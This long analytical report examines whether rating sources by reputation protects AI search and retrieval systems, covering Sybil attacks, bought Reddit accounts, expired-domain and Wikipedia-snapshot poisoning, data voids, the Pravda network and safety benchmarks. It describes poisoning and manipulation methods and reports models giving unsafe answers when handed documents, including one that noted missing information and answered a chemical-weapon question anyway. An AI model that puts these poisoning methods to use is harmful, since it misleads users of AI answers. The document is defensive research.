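One person can pose as many by running fake accounts that vote for each other's posts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. An attacker can also buy votes. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found them advertised at two cents each, though Reddit may cancel them. Old accounts are for sale too. In 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* (2024), a marketer recommends buying one "with a lot of trust" so that obvious advertising will stay up.

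Websites can change hands in the same way. Many collections of images for training AI are lists of web addresses, and whoever uses the list downloads whatever is at each address at the time. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that some of the domains had lapsed since the lists were created, so anyone could buy them and change the images. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections.

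They studied training data, but an allowlist has the same weakness. It lists domains, so a site keeps its rating even after a new owner takes over the domain. For a fixed collection, a developer can store a digital fingerprint of each file and reject any file that has changed. This won't work for live web search, because legitimate pages change all the time. A developer could instead watch registration records and reset a site's rating when its domain lapses. Google similarly treats the misuse of expired domains as spam.

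Attackers don't always need a domain that once had a good reputation, either. PPC Land mentions a 2025 experiment that used expired domains to change answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity. The domains had a "domain rating" below 5, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures links from other sites. They had almost no reputation to inherit, so the experiment is better evidence that the AI systems weren't checking reputation than that the attackers had exploited it.

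Carlini and colleagues also found that an attacker could exploit Wikipedia's reputation with edits that last only briefly. Wikipedia regularly publishes a copy of all its articles and copies them in a fairly predictable order, so an attacker could change an article shortly before it is copied. Even if editors undid the change within minutes, it would remain in the latest copy until Wikipedia published another. The researchers estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of articles this way if nobody took countermeasures, though they didn't edit any themselves. Such changes could reach AI systems that retrieve from a stored copy of Wikipedia, as Lewis and colleagues' system did.

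False text can also stay on the live site for years. Zhang and colleagues mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor who created hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that nobody exposed for more than a decade.

The slowest method is to earn trust first by doing honest work. xz Utils is a data-compression tool used by most versions of the Linux operating system, and for years one volunteer maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the volunteer was too slow and pressed for a second maintainer. Jia Tan got the role, and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden back door that could have given an attacker control of many computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Few systems had installed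 the new versions by then.

No rating of Jia Tan's past work would have prevented the back door, because the past work was good. Freund found it by examining what the software did, which is a check on content. A false claim about a supplement is harder to catch this way, because it causes no slowdown for someone to notice.

### Why cheap accounts limit any reputation system

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick explained part of the problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They modelled a community whose members can cooperate or cheat and can return under a new name at no cost. The community can't punish a cheat by treating them worse than a newcomer, because the cheat can become a newcomer. Reputation therefore deters abuse only if

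value of an established account − value of a new account ≥ gain from one abuse

Suppose a planted recommendation earns a company $200, and an established account is worth only $50 more to it than a new one. The company then does better to plant the recommendation, lose the account and start again. The community can make established accounts more valuable relative to new ones by restricting new accounts, for instance by hiding their posts until they have contributed for a while. But this also burdens honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick showed that this burden is unavoidable as long as people can freely create new accounts, and that no other arrangement does much better.

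A market in old accounts lets attackers bypass the waiting period for newcomers, however long it is. If anyone can buy an established account for $50, losing one costs an attacker about $50. At the other extreme, the xz attacker had enough to gain to justify years of waiting. AI search also raises the gain from abuse, since one comment can influence answers to many people who never visit Reddit. Restrictions that used to deter marketers may no longer be strict enough.

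Friedman and Resnick suggested charging for entry or giving each person one identifier that they can't replace. Reddit's checks that a user is human are a partial step towards the second, but Novaknown notes that Reddit requires them only when it already suspects a bot. A person paid to post would pass them anyway.

*Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman, 2005) proves that fake accounts can defeat any symmetric formula that turns votes or links into useful rankings. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of votes or links, not on whose they are. An attacker can copy the entire network by creating one fake account for every real one, with the same votes among the fakes. The fake copy of the most trusted member then has the same pattern of votes as the real one, so the formula has to give both the same score.

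PageRank is symmetric, so the pill shop could reach first place by adding four empty pages. RA-RAG's first round is also symmetric because it gives every source the same weight. Cheng and Friedman found that a formula can resist fake accounts if it measures trust outwards from particular members. TrustRank starts from hand-checked pages, but the shop could still multiply the trust it got from the forum's single link. A developer who rates sources by votes or links needs both trusted starting points and a limit on how much trust can pass through any one of them.

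### Rating something smaller than a site

The simplest response to spam on a site is to use the whole site less, and OpenAI may have done this with Reddit. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* reports that the analytics firm Promptwatch found Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search citations fell from 3.83% in late July and early August 2026 to 0.52% in mid-August. Relevant Audience's *Reddit's ChatGPT citation share fell 86 percent* notes that Promptwatch couldn't rule out a fault in its data. But OtterlyAI measured almost the same fall, from 4.01% to 0.44%, so the drop was probably real.

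The cause of the change is unknown. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these systems closely, looked for a new instruction against using Reddit and couldn't find one. The change could have been a defence against spam or a side effect of some other change to search.

ChatGPT can apparently also choose a single community to search. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, reports a case in which it searched one Reddit community and took six of its eight citations from there. Rating communities makes sense because some moderate much more than others, but none of the trials described here tested whether an AI system gives better answers when it uses only well-moderated ones.

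A community rating would also need protection against communities that attackers run themselves. Ahmed told Bloomberg that some clients in niche industries had got into AI answers by creating a community and becoming its moderators. The usual measures of moderation quality would be worthless there, because the advertiser decides what to remove. Requiring a community to be several years old would have excluded OtterlyAI's four communities, but it wouldn't help if an attacker could take over an old one. When Zhang and colleagues simulated text planted throughout an established community, 20–51% of reports named the invented item.

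Account age is another possible signal, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. A minimum age would keep out new accounts, but not older ones that were bought or that a company prepared in advance. Many AI systems would also have trouble applying it, because a short search extract may not show who wrote the text, and the developer would need data from the site itself. An account's full history is probably more useful than its age. In the skin-spray case, for example, the account kept returning to one product.

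A delay before indexing would give moderators time to act. Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar delay for copies of Wikipedia, so that editors' corrections could reach the copy before anyone used it. A week's delay would have kept out Ahmed's posts if Reddit removed them within that week, but not OtterlyAI's communities, which lasted about two months.

Delays longer than a day may add little. On Stack Overflow, most of the repairs that authors and editors made to reported faults within a year came in the first day. If moderators deal with planted posts in the same way, a one-day delay would achieve most of what a one-year delay could. It would also do much less harm to answers about recent events. But those repairs fixed programming faults that somebody had already noticed, so they are only a rough guide, and the delay still needs a direct test on planted posts.

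An AI system should also recheck pages after indexing them. OtterlyAI's communities kept appearing in answers for weeks after Reddit deleted them. A system that confirmed a page still existed before using it could have dropped them on the day of the ban.

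## What happens when no trusted source covers the question?

Judging documents by their source helps only if at least one relevant document comes from a good source, and for some questions none does. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's search engine Bing called these gaps data voids. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines them as search terms for which the relevant material is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. In a data void, a retrieval system can answer from weak sources with a warning, decline to answer, or exclude the weak sources and answer from whatever remains.

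### Why the top result can still be bad

If every page a search finds is bad, ranking them still puts a bad page first. Suppose a search about a new supplement finds only three pages, all on unknown sites, with similarities to the question of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give unknown sources a reliability prior of 0.35, which lowers the scores to 0.32, 0.28 and 0.25. The order stays the same, and the model still receives all three pages. The system can use the ratings to detect this problem only if it also checks whether any document comes from a source above some minimum rating.

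Some voids last for years because few people write about the subject. When Golebiewski and boyd searched for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, the first page of results was mostly automatically generated pages about things like weather and property. Anyone who wrote a page about the place could probably have gotten it into those first results.

Breaking news suddenly raises questions that no trusted source has covered yet. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people spread the false claim that he belonged to the left-wing Antifa movement. Newsweek then ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but search results cut off the attribution, so a reputable outlet appeared to confirm the rumour. AI tools have the same problem. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns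 New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated false accusations against James Talarico, a Texas Senate candidate, from a Russia-linked fake video that appeared in October 2026.

When no trusted source covers a question, a single page can be enough to fill the gap. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 harmless topics, such as the claim that small aircraft are always red, and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers. This rose to 42.3% for the 41 pages that were easier for search engines to find, which implies that the other 15 almost never appeared. Phrasing the questions sceptically made little difference.

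The models added a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used. The questions contained the invented terms or claims, so these figures apply to people who have already heard a rumour and want to check it. They don't show how often a general question would lead to a planted page.

### Declining to answer

A trial in Iceland gives some idea of how many answers a system loses by declining. Shortly before a referendum on reopening membership talks with the European Union, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues tested a public service that answers questions about the EU (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, 2026). Google's Gemini answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service and once from the open web. Five social-science students with a background in European affairs reviewed most of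 the answers.

| | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Were factually accurate, among those that answered the question | 89% | 85% |

The second row isn't a fair comparison, because reviewers could flag curated articles only as out of date and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The difference in accuracy in the third row was not statistically significant.

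Of the model's answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that the articles were insufficient. This is good for safety, but the service would have left about half of its users without an answer. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so a current collection would presumably do better. Among the 179 questions that reviewers assessed with both the articles and web search, web search answered 82 that the articles didn't, and the articles answered 8 that web search didn't.

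A system that declines can still tell the user that it found no reputable report. How much this says about the claim depends on whether reputable outlets would have covered it if it were true. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that reputable outlets would miss it 10% of the time if it were true and would never report it if it were false. If the system finds no report, the probability that the claim is true falls to

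(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%

The capture of a town in a closely watched war is this kind of claim. Those outlets might miss a change to a village's bin collections 95% of the time, so their silence lowers the probability of that claim only to 49%. A system that treated the outlets' silence the same way in both cases would wrongly cast doubt on a lot of true local information.

### Answering with a warning

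The most direct evidence on warnings is in the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). The researchers based their questions on known data voids, which are topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets cover little or not at all. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large these questions, and each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims.

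| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Flagged or contradicted it, among answers that repeated it | 60% | 20% |
| Presented it as true, among answers that repeated it | 28% | 48% |
| Presented it as true, among all 128 answers | about 20% | about 34% |

The last row can be calculated from the first and third, and it is the best measure of harm. The 70% and 71% include answers that repeated a claim to reject it, much as the adapted TrustRAG often mentioned a false answer without endorsing it. The questions were also chosen to expose a weakness in the models, so none of the percentages apply to ordinary use.

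One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, in Ukraine. According to the Global Disinformation Index, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. Mistral answered "Yes" in one reply, but its answers varied when the researchers asked it eight times. Some rejected the claim or warned about it, while others attributed it without comment or stated it as fact, so whether a user got a warning depended partly on chance.

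Claude read more high-risk sites than Mistral, including Russian state outlets that the researchers never saw Mistral read, yet it presented fewer claims as true. Reading a bad source may do less damage than failing to tell the user where a claim came from. A developer can help by giving the model each document's origin and any known rating along with the text, though it would be better to test whether this makes warnings more consistent.

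### Excluding the weak sources

The researchers also tried blocking 191 sites for Claude. The blocklist reduced the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to 1, but the researchers detected no change in how often Claude agreed with the claim.

The report gives the figures for agreement as "10 vs. 13 of 34" without labeling the two numbers. The preceding comparison lists the result without the list of blocked sites first. If the order is the same here, agreement rose from 10 answers to 13 when the researchers blocked the sites.

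A difference of three is far too small to show that the list did harm. Only pairs in which Claude's agreement changed are informative. In the clearest possible case, three answers switched to agreeing with the claim and none switched the other way. If a change in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way

2 × (½)³ = 25%

of the time. If some answers also switched the other way, the evidence would be weaker still. To pass the usual 5% threshold, at least six answers would have had to change, all in the same direction (2 × (½)⁶ = 3%). Even a fall in agreement from 10 answers to 5 would not have been enough. The test can't rule out a useful benefit or a moderate harm, and any repeated questions among the 34 pairs would make it weaker.

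The Global Disinformation Index produces site ratings, so it has an interest in showing that exclusion lists work. Even so, it calls these lists only a partial solution, and its own test gives no evidence that they make answers more accurate.

A blocklist might not help, for at least two reasons. The same claim may appear on sites that aren't on the list. Also, if a blog has copied a state news agency's report without naming the agency, blocking the agency could remove the clue that led Claude to doubt the claim. Claude would then see what looks like an independent report.

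A test by NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings, had a much better result. *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a system that combines a filter based on NewsGuard's ratings with the company's database of debunked claims. The system repeated none of the false claims in 30 prompts, while ten leading chatbots repeated them 20% of the time. NewsGuard didn't report how the ratings filter performed without the database, and it compared the system with other chatbots rather than with the same model unprotected.

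The debunks probably mattered a great deal, since they gave the model a reliable document where there had been none. Golebiewski and boyd made a similar argument about search engines in 2018, warning that new malicious pages can easily replace removed ones unless somebody supplies good material. But NewsGuard tested claims it had already debunked, and the system would have no such document for a rumour that started an hour ago.

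### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of nearly 300 sites that pose as news outlets and republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Writing for NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network floods the web to change AI systems' answers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In their audit, ten chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time.

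There is good evidence that some propagandists want this to happen. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Ridl, citing research by the American Sunlight Project, reports that the Pravda sites have almost no genuine visitors. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans by a different Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, to build reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that would influence chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a non-Russian example, a fake US think tank funded by Israel that published about a hundred reports in nine days.

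That intent doesn't prove the flooding worked. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because better sources haven't covered the question. If so, the sites should turn up mostly for obscure claims that nobody else has covered, whereas successful flooding should make them turn up in answers to many kinds of question, including well-known ones.

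In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots. They asked each chatbot every question four times from each of two countries, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims, such as NATO troops fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
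| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The gap explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is thin. The first row covers only three questions, and nearly all the citations came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers also wrote the obscure questions to match Pravda stories, which made those stories the most relevant pages available.

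They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing them all and counting as failures some answers that had flagged a claim as false. The last criticism may be only partly right, because The Decoder's breakdown of the audit has a separate category for debunked claims, with 48.2% of answers. Still, a 33% rate on prompts chosen for their difficulty is compatible with a very low rate in everyday use.

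The explanations can also both be true. Flooding puts a false article online, and a gap in coverage leaves a chatbot with nothing better to cite. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, argues that propagandists exploit such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target gaps, but they think such a campaign would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda sites copy almost everything.

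A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), fits neither explanation well. It used 18,263 answers from four AI assistants, collected during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to these sources, and most of the rest were to openly state-run media and institutions. This is evidence against flooding by Pravda as the main cause. The sources also appeared most often in answers on well-documented topics, which is evidence against data voids.

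Language may explain part of this. A subject can have plenty of good coverage in Latvian and much less in Russian, so an assistant that searches in the user's language may find fewer good sources for a Russian speaker than for a Latvian speaker. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the assistants retrieve documents. If they are right, searching in several languages might help more than blocking the Pravda network.

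Public criticism of the network could make the problem worse. In *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a non-profit that audits algorithms, suggests that articles exposing Pravda sites could push them up search results, because PageRank treats a link as an endorsement even when the article is critical. Wikipedia has also linked to the sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 28 such links in Bashkir and 25 in Tatar, two minority languages of Russia.

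### What exclusion costs

An allowlist excludes every source that nobody has rated, which is almost all of the web. Yang and Menczer used a list of 5.5 million popular sites, and only 0.14% of them were also on Lin and colleagues' list of rated news sites. NewsGuard's longer list would cover at most 0.6%. Raters concentrate on popular news sites, so coverage is much better for a question about a national election than for one about a rare plant disease.

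A milder penalty can also push the best source below a less useful one. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a polling place has moved, and the article's similarity to a voter's question is 0.90. If the newspaper counts as an unknown source, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's priors give the article a score of 0.32. A national newspaper's general guide to voting, with a similarity of 0.50 and a prior of 0.75, scores 0.38 and ranks higher. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that US election rules often differ between counties and can change from one election to the next, so the national guide may be accurate and still send the voter to the wrong place.

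New sites need time to earn a rating and may get few readers until they have one. Members of a specialist forum may be the only people who have written about a fault in an old machine. Blocking all forums did little measurable harm to Zhang and colleagues' reports, but those reports were on popular consumer topics that other sources also covered. If the only page about repairing a 1970s synthesiser is a forum post, answering with a warning seems better than declining. A wrong answer about whether an unknown supplement is safe for a child could do much more damage, so it would be better to decline that question.

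Choosing sources by reputation hurts small languages more because they have fewer rated sources. Most Wikipedia editions, for example, have a short source list or none. Even a ban that looks neutral can affect one group of users far more than another. Blocking every hostile-state source in the Latvian study would have changed the citations in about a third of the Russian answers but only one in 25 of the Latvian ones. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the answers generally factual, so some of the blocked pages would have supported true statements.

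Asking a model to prefer trusted sources avoids banning all others, but it may have little effect. When Einarsson and colleagues listed trusted domains in the web-search prompt, the share of citations to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%. In the 287 web-search answers they studied, the model never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, even though RÚV was available on the open web.

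A developer can reduce these problems by recording "unrated" separately from "unreliable", which Alwasiak and colleagues' system didn't do. The developer should also count how many of the questions people actually ask return at least one relevant document from a rated source. An overall average isn't enough, because coverage can vary by type of question. In the Icelandic trial, the curated articles left 31% of questions about the referendum itself unanswered, compared with 59% of questions about the positions in the debate.

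## Do reputable sources make a system's answers truthful and safe?

A system can retrieve a reputable source on the right subject and still give a wrong or harmful answer. The model may rely on a worse document retrieved with it, or the reputable source may not answer the question. A reputable source can also be accurate about something dangerous, such as how a type of bomb works.

### Which sources models favour

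A model that already gave more weight to a government agency than to a stranger on social media would need less protection from bad documents. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models for such preferences. Each model received two tables about the same person, building or other subject. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two answers. The subjects were fictional, so the model couldn't answer from memory.

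The researchers ran each conflict without sources, then again with an invented source for each table, such as a town's civil registry for one and a username for the other. They measured the difference:

preference for source A = Pr[answer A, sources named] − Pr[answer A, no sources named]

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 60% when the registry supports A and the username supports B. Its preference for the registry is then 10 percentage points.

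All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. Overall, governments ranked first, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the models ranked both governments and newspapers above both named people and social-media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. This preference for popularity is worse than the others, because popularity is a poor guide to accuracy and an attacker may be able to buy followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

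Repetition could reverse the models' ranking of sources. When two social-media users supported one answer in two identical tables and a government agency supported another in a single table, all 13 models favoured the users' answer. They did the same when both tables came from one user, but favoured the agency's answer when the two users' names appeared above one shared table. Repeating the text evidently changed the answer, while the number of sources hardly mattered.

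A filter for exact duplicates would have solved this problem, since the tables were identical, but it wouldn't catch reworded copies like PoisonedRAG's. Telling the models to assess each source and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, to give the same answer with or without repetition. The training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 when claims from governments and social-media users conflicted. Before the training, the model's preference for governments over social-media users was only 3.4 points, too little to change many answers.

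What a model says about a source's credibility doesn't reliably predict how it will use that source. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible and compared the replies with the models' choices between tables. Of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference was in the same direction as the choices but stronger in 139, and in the opposite direction in 38. The earlier studies that had models score news sites therefore don't show how the same models would treat those sites' articles in a prompt.

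The models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred official sources, while the research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested often repeated a recommendation from a single user-generated page. Differences between the tests may explain these results. Schuster and colleagues labelled every source clearly and made the models choose between two incompatible claims, whereas a web search extract may not show that a sentence came from an anonymous comment. Also, no official page said that the invented products didn't exist, so even a model with a strong preference for official sources would have had no official claim to choose.

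A developer can fix the first problem by labelling each document with its origin. The second is harder, because the model would have to doubt a claim when its only source is weak. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to a question that nothing in the prompt could settle. When the prompt named the sources, eight of the 13 models still gave that option an average probability below 10%.

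### Changing only the corpus

To find out whether a better corpus produces better answers, researchers have to change the corpus and keep everything else the same. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, did this with 7,663 multiple-choice questions. Three of their five question sets came from medical exams and two were about research findings. GPT-3.5 answered each question from 32 passages, which a combination of four retrievers had selected. These are the average percentages of correct answers for the two types of question set:

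| Corpus | Exam questions | Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 55 |
| PubMed (research abstracts) | 64 | 78 |
| StatPearls (clinical reference articles) | 64 | 45 |
| 18 medical textbooks | 66 | 46 |
| Wikipedia | 64 | 52 |
| All four | 67 | 79 |

Retrieving from medical textbooks, which have an excellent reputation, lowered scores on the research questions by about nine points compared with using no documents. Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, lowered them less. Coverage probably explains these results. PubMed contained the studies behind the questions, and for one of the two sets the retriever ranked the right abstract first about 80% of the time. A textbook might describe the disease without mentioning the study, and the model may then have relied too heavily on passages that didn't help.

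Adding Wikipedia and the other collections to PubMed did no harm on average. Retrieval by relevance is probably part of the reason, since Wikipedia supplied a much smaller share of the retrieved passages than of the whole corpus. Nobody had planted false text in these collections, so the result doesn't show that mixing sources is safe when an attacker does.

Good documents can also make a model less accurate on questions it could already answer. With all four collections, GPT-4's accuracy rose sharply on the research questions but fell by 1–3 points on each set of exam questions. Newer models can answer more questions without retrieval, so it may help them mainly with recent or obscure facts.

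Li and Zhu (2026), in *MRAG*, made a similar comparison that included live web search, again with GPT-3.5. Here are the percentages of correct answers for one set of each type:

| Corpus | MedQA (exam questions) | PubMedQA (research questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 36.7 |
| Medical | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| General | 63.6 | 57.4 |
| Medical and general | 67.3 | 68.7 |
| Web search | 66.3 | 60.2 |

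With text retrieved from the web, the system did about as well on exam questions as it did with the medical corpus, but it scored eight points lower on research questions. Restricting this system to medical literature would therefore help mainly with research questions.

The two studies had conflicting results for general sources. Wikipedia lowered GPT-3.5's score on PubMedQA from 36% to 31% in Xiong and colleagues' test, while Li and Zhu's general corpus raised it by about 21 points. The studies used different retrievers, prompts and numbers of passages, any of which could have contributed to the difference. The effect of a corpus evidently depends on the rest of the system, so developers should repeat the comparison on their own systems.

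Neither study isolates the effect of reputation, because the collections also differ in size and subject. A test of reputation alone would have to compare two collections that answer the same questions equally fully, one from reputable sources and one from obscure ones. The Icelandic trial comes closest, and it found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between expert articles and the open web.

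### Harmless documents and harmful answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether models that refuse dangerous requests stay safe when the documents they're given are harmless. The test used 11 models and 5,592 questions that a model shouldn't answer. For each question, the system retrieved five paragraphs from Wikipedia and instructed the model to use only those. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

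Eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. The researchers also had two models check the documents, and they found no harmful answer to the question in 94.7% of the retrieved sets. Here are the percentages of unsafe answers for five of the models:

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
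| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Harmful documents were much more dangerous but also rare. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers with retrieval was

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

so about four-fifths of the unsafe answers came from harmless documents. Removing every harmful page from the corpus would have left most of the problem.

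An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two causes. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as turning an article about how to counter climate-change denial into a speech promoting denial. At other times it ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details from its own training. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't prepare a model well for requests to answer from documents, because most of that training is done without documents.

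Gemma-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the safest models with retrieval. Gemma probably seemed safe only because it was bad at using documents, since it also refused 22% of harmless questions. Claude refused only 4% of these questions and had the highest accuracy of the 11 models, which shows that a model can use documents well without becoming much less safe.

"Unsafe" here includes tailored financial advice and unauthorised legal advice as well as malware, so a rate of 9% doesn't mean that 9% of the answers would help someone hurt people.

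Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran a more controlled test on five open models. They wrote harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles answer and chose the documents themselves, so the quality of the retriever didn't affect the results. The documents either included the article with the answer, covered the same topic without giving the answer, or were about something unrelated, such as gardens. These are the percentages of 346 questions for which each model gave the correct, and therefore potentially harmful, answer:

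| Model | No documents | Includes the answer | Same topic only | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 26 | 75 | 9 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26 | 91 | 19 | 1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10 | 41 | 13 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 | 83 | 17 | 2 |

The second column of figures is the most worrying for curation by source. All the harmful answers came from Wikipedia, and checking the source's accuracy would not have stopped them, because the information was accurate. For a question like this, a more accurate source makes the answer more dangerous. A developer who wants to keep such information out has to check what the page is about.

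Documents on the same topic were much less harmful than An and colleagues' results would suggest. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also used three safety models to judge the answers. By this measure, documents on the same topic clearly increased the rate of harmful answers only for Qwen. Phi's rate rose slightly, and the other three models stayed near their usual rates or fell below them. Qwen refused one question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. When given documents on the topic, it wrote that they didn't contain the answer but then answered anyway, whereas with unrelated documents it wrote the same thing and stopped.

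The two studies used different kinds of requests, which may explain part of the gap. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to write harmful text or give specialist advice, such as legal advice. An and colleagues included both, and a model can write a misleading speech from almost any article on the subject. The questions in the newer study had specific answers, which a model without the right article would have to produce from its training.

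Unrelated documents produced the safest behaviour, so a longer prompt isn't enough to make a model unsafe. But part of this safety came from a lack of information. In many refusals, the model said that the documents didn't cover the question, and it might have answered if given better ones.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser didn't test commercial models because the questions would have broken the companies' terms of use. The commercial models in An and colleagues' study are now old, so neither study shows how today's leading chatbots would behave. Testing any model's safety without documents can badly underestimate how often it answers unsafely when given documents. Such tests are more useful for choosing between models, since An and colleagues found that the safest models without documents were mostly also the safest with them.

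### Why audits of chatbots disagree

Two audits from the summer of 2026 gave different impressions of how chatbots handle state propaganda. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, written for the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake Russian human-rights organisation under EU and US sanctions. They tested five models on 50 claims from ten of its articles, in English, French and German. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the 3,000 responses served the organisation's aims, and another 30.9% dealt with its claims without warning users about the source. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52% rejected the claims in some way.

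NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The US broadcaster and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

NPR marked answers more strictly than Demos did, so stricter marking by Demos doesn't explain the gap. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It counted mixed answers as failures. For instance, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Demos's 52% includes any kind of rejection, so NPR's rule would probably have lowered it.

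The choice of models probably matters more. NPR tested the chatbots that people use, with web access. Demos's models included GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI says was available only to developers and has since been retired. Mistral objected that its raw model differs from its finished product. The claims also differed. The stories NPR used had spread widely, and NewsGuard had written fact-checks that some chatbots may have found. Demos used lurid claims from a single organisation, such as one about soldiers' corpses in meat products, and other outlets may not have bothered to deny them.

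The wording of the questions can change the result even more. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude on seven false stories for *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, published by the Armenian news site CivilNet. They worded each question in three ways and asked each wording twice in each of three languages, which gave 504 answers.

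| Type of question | Answers with direct propaganda |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.2% |
| Leading, with a false premise | 4.2% |
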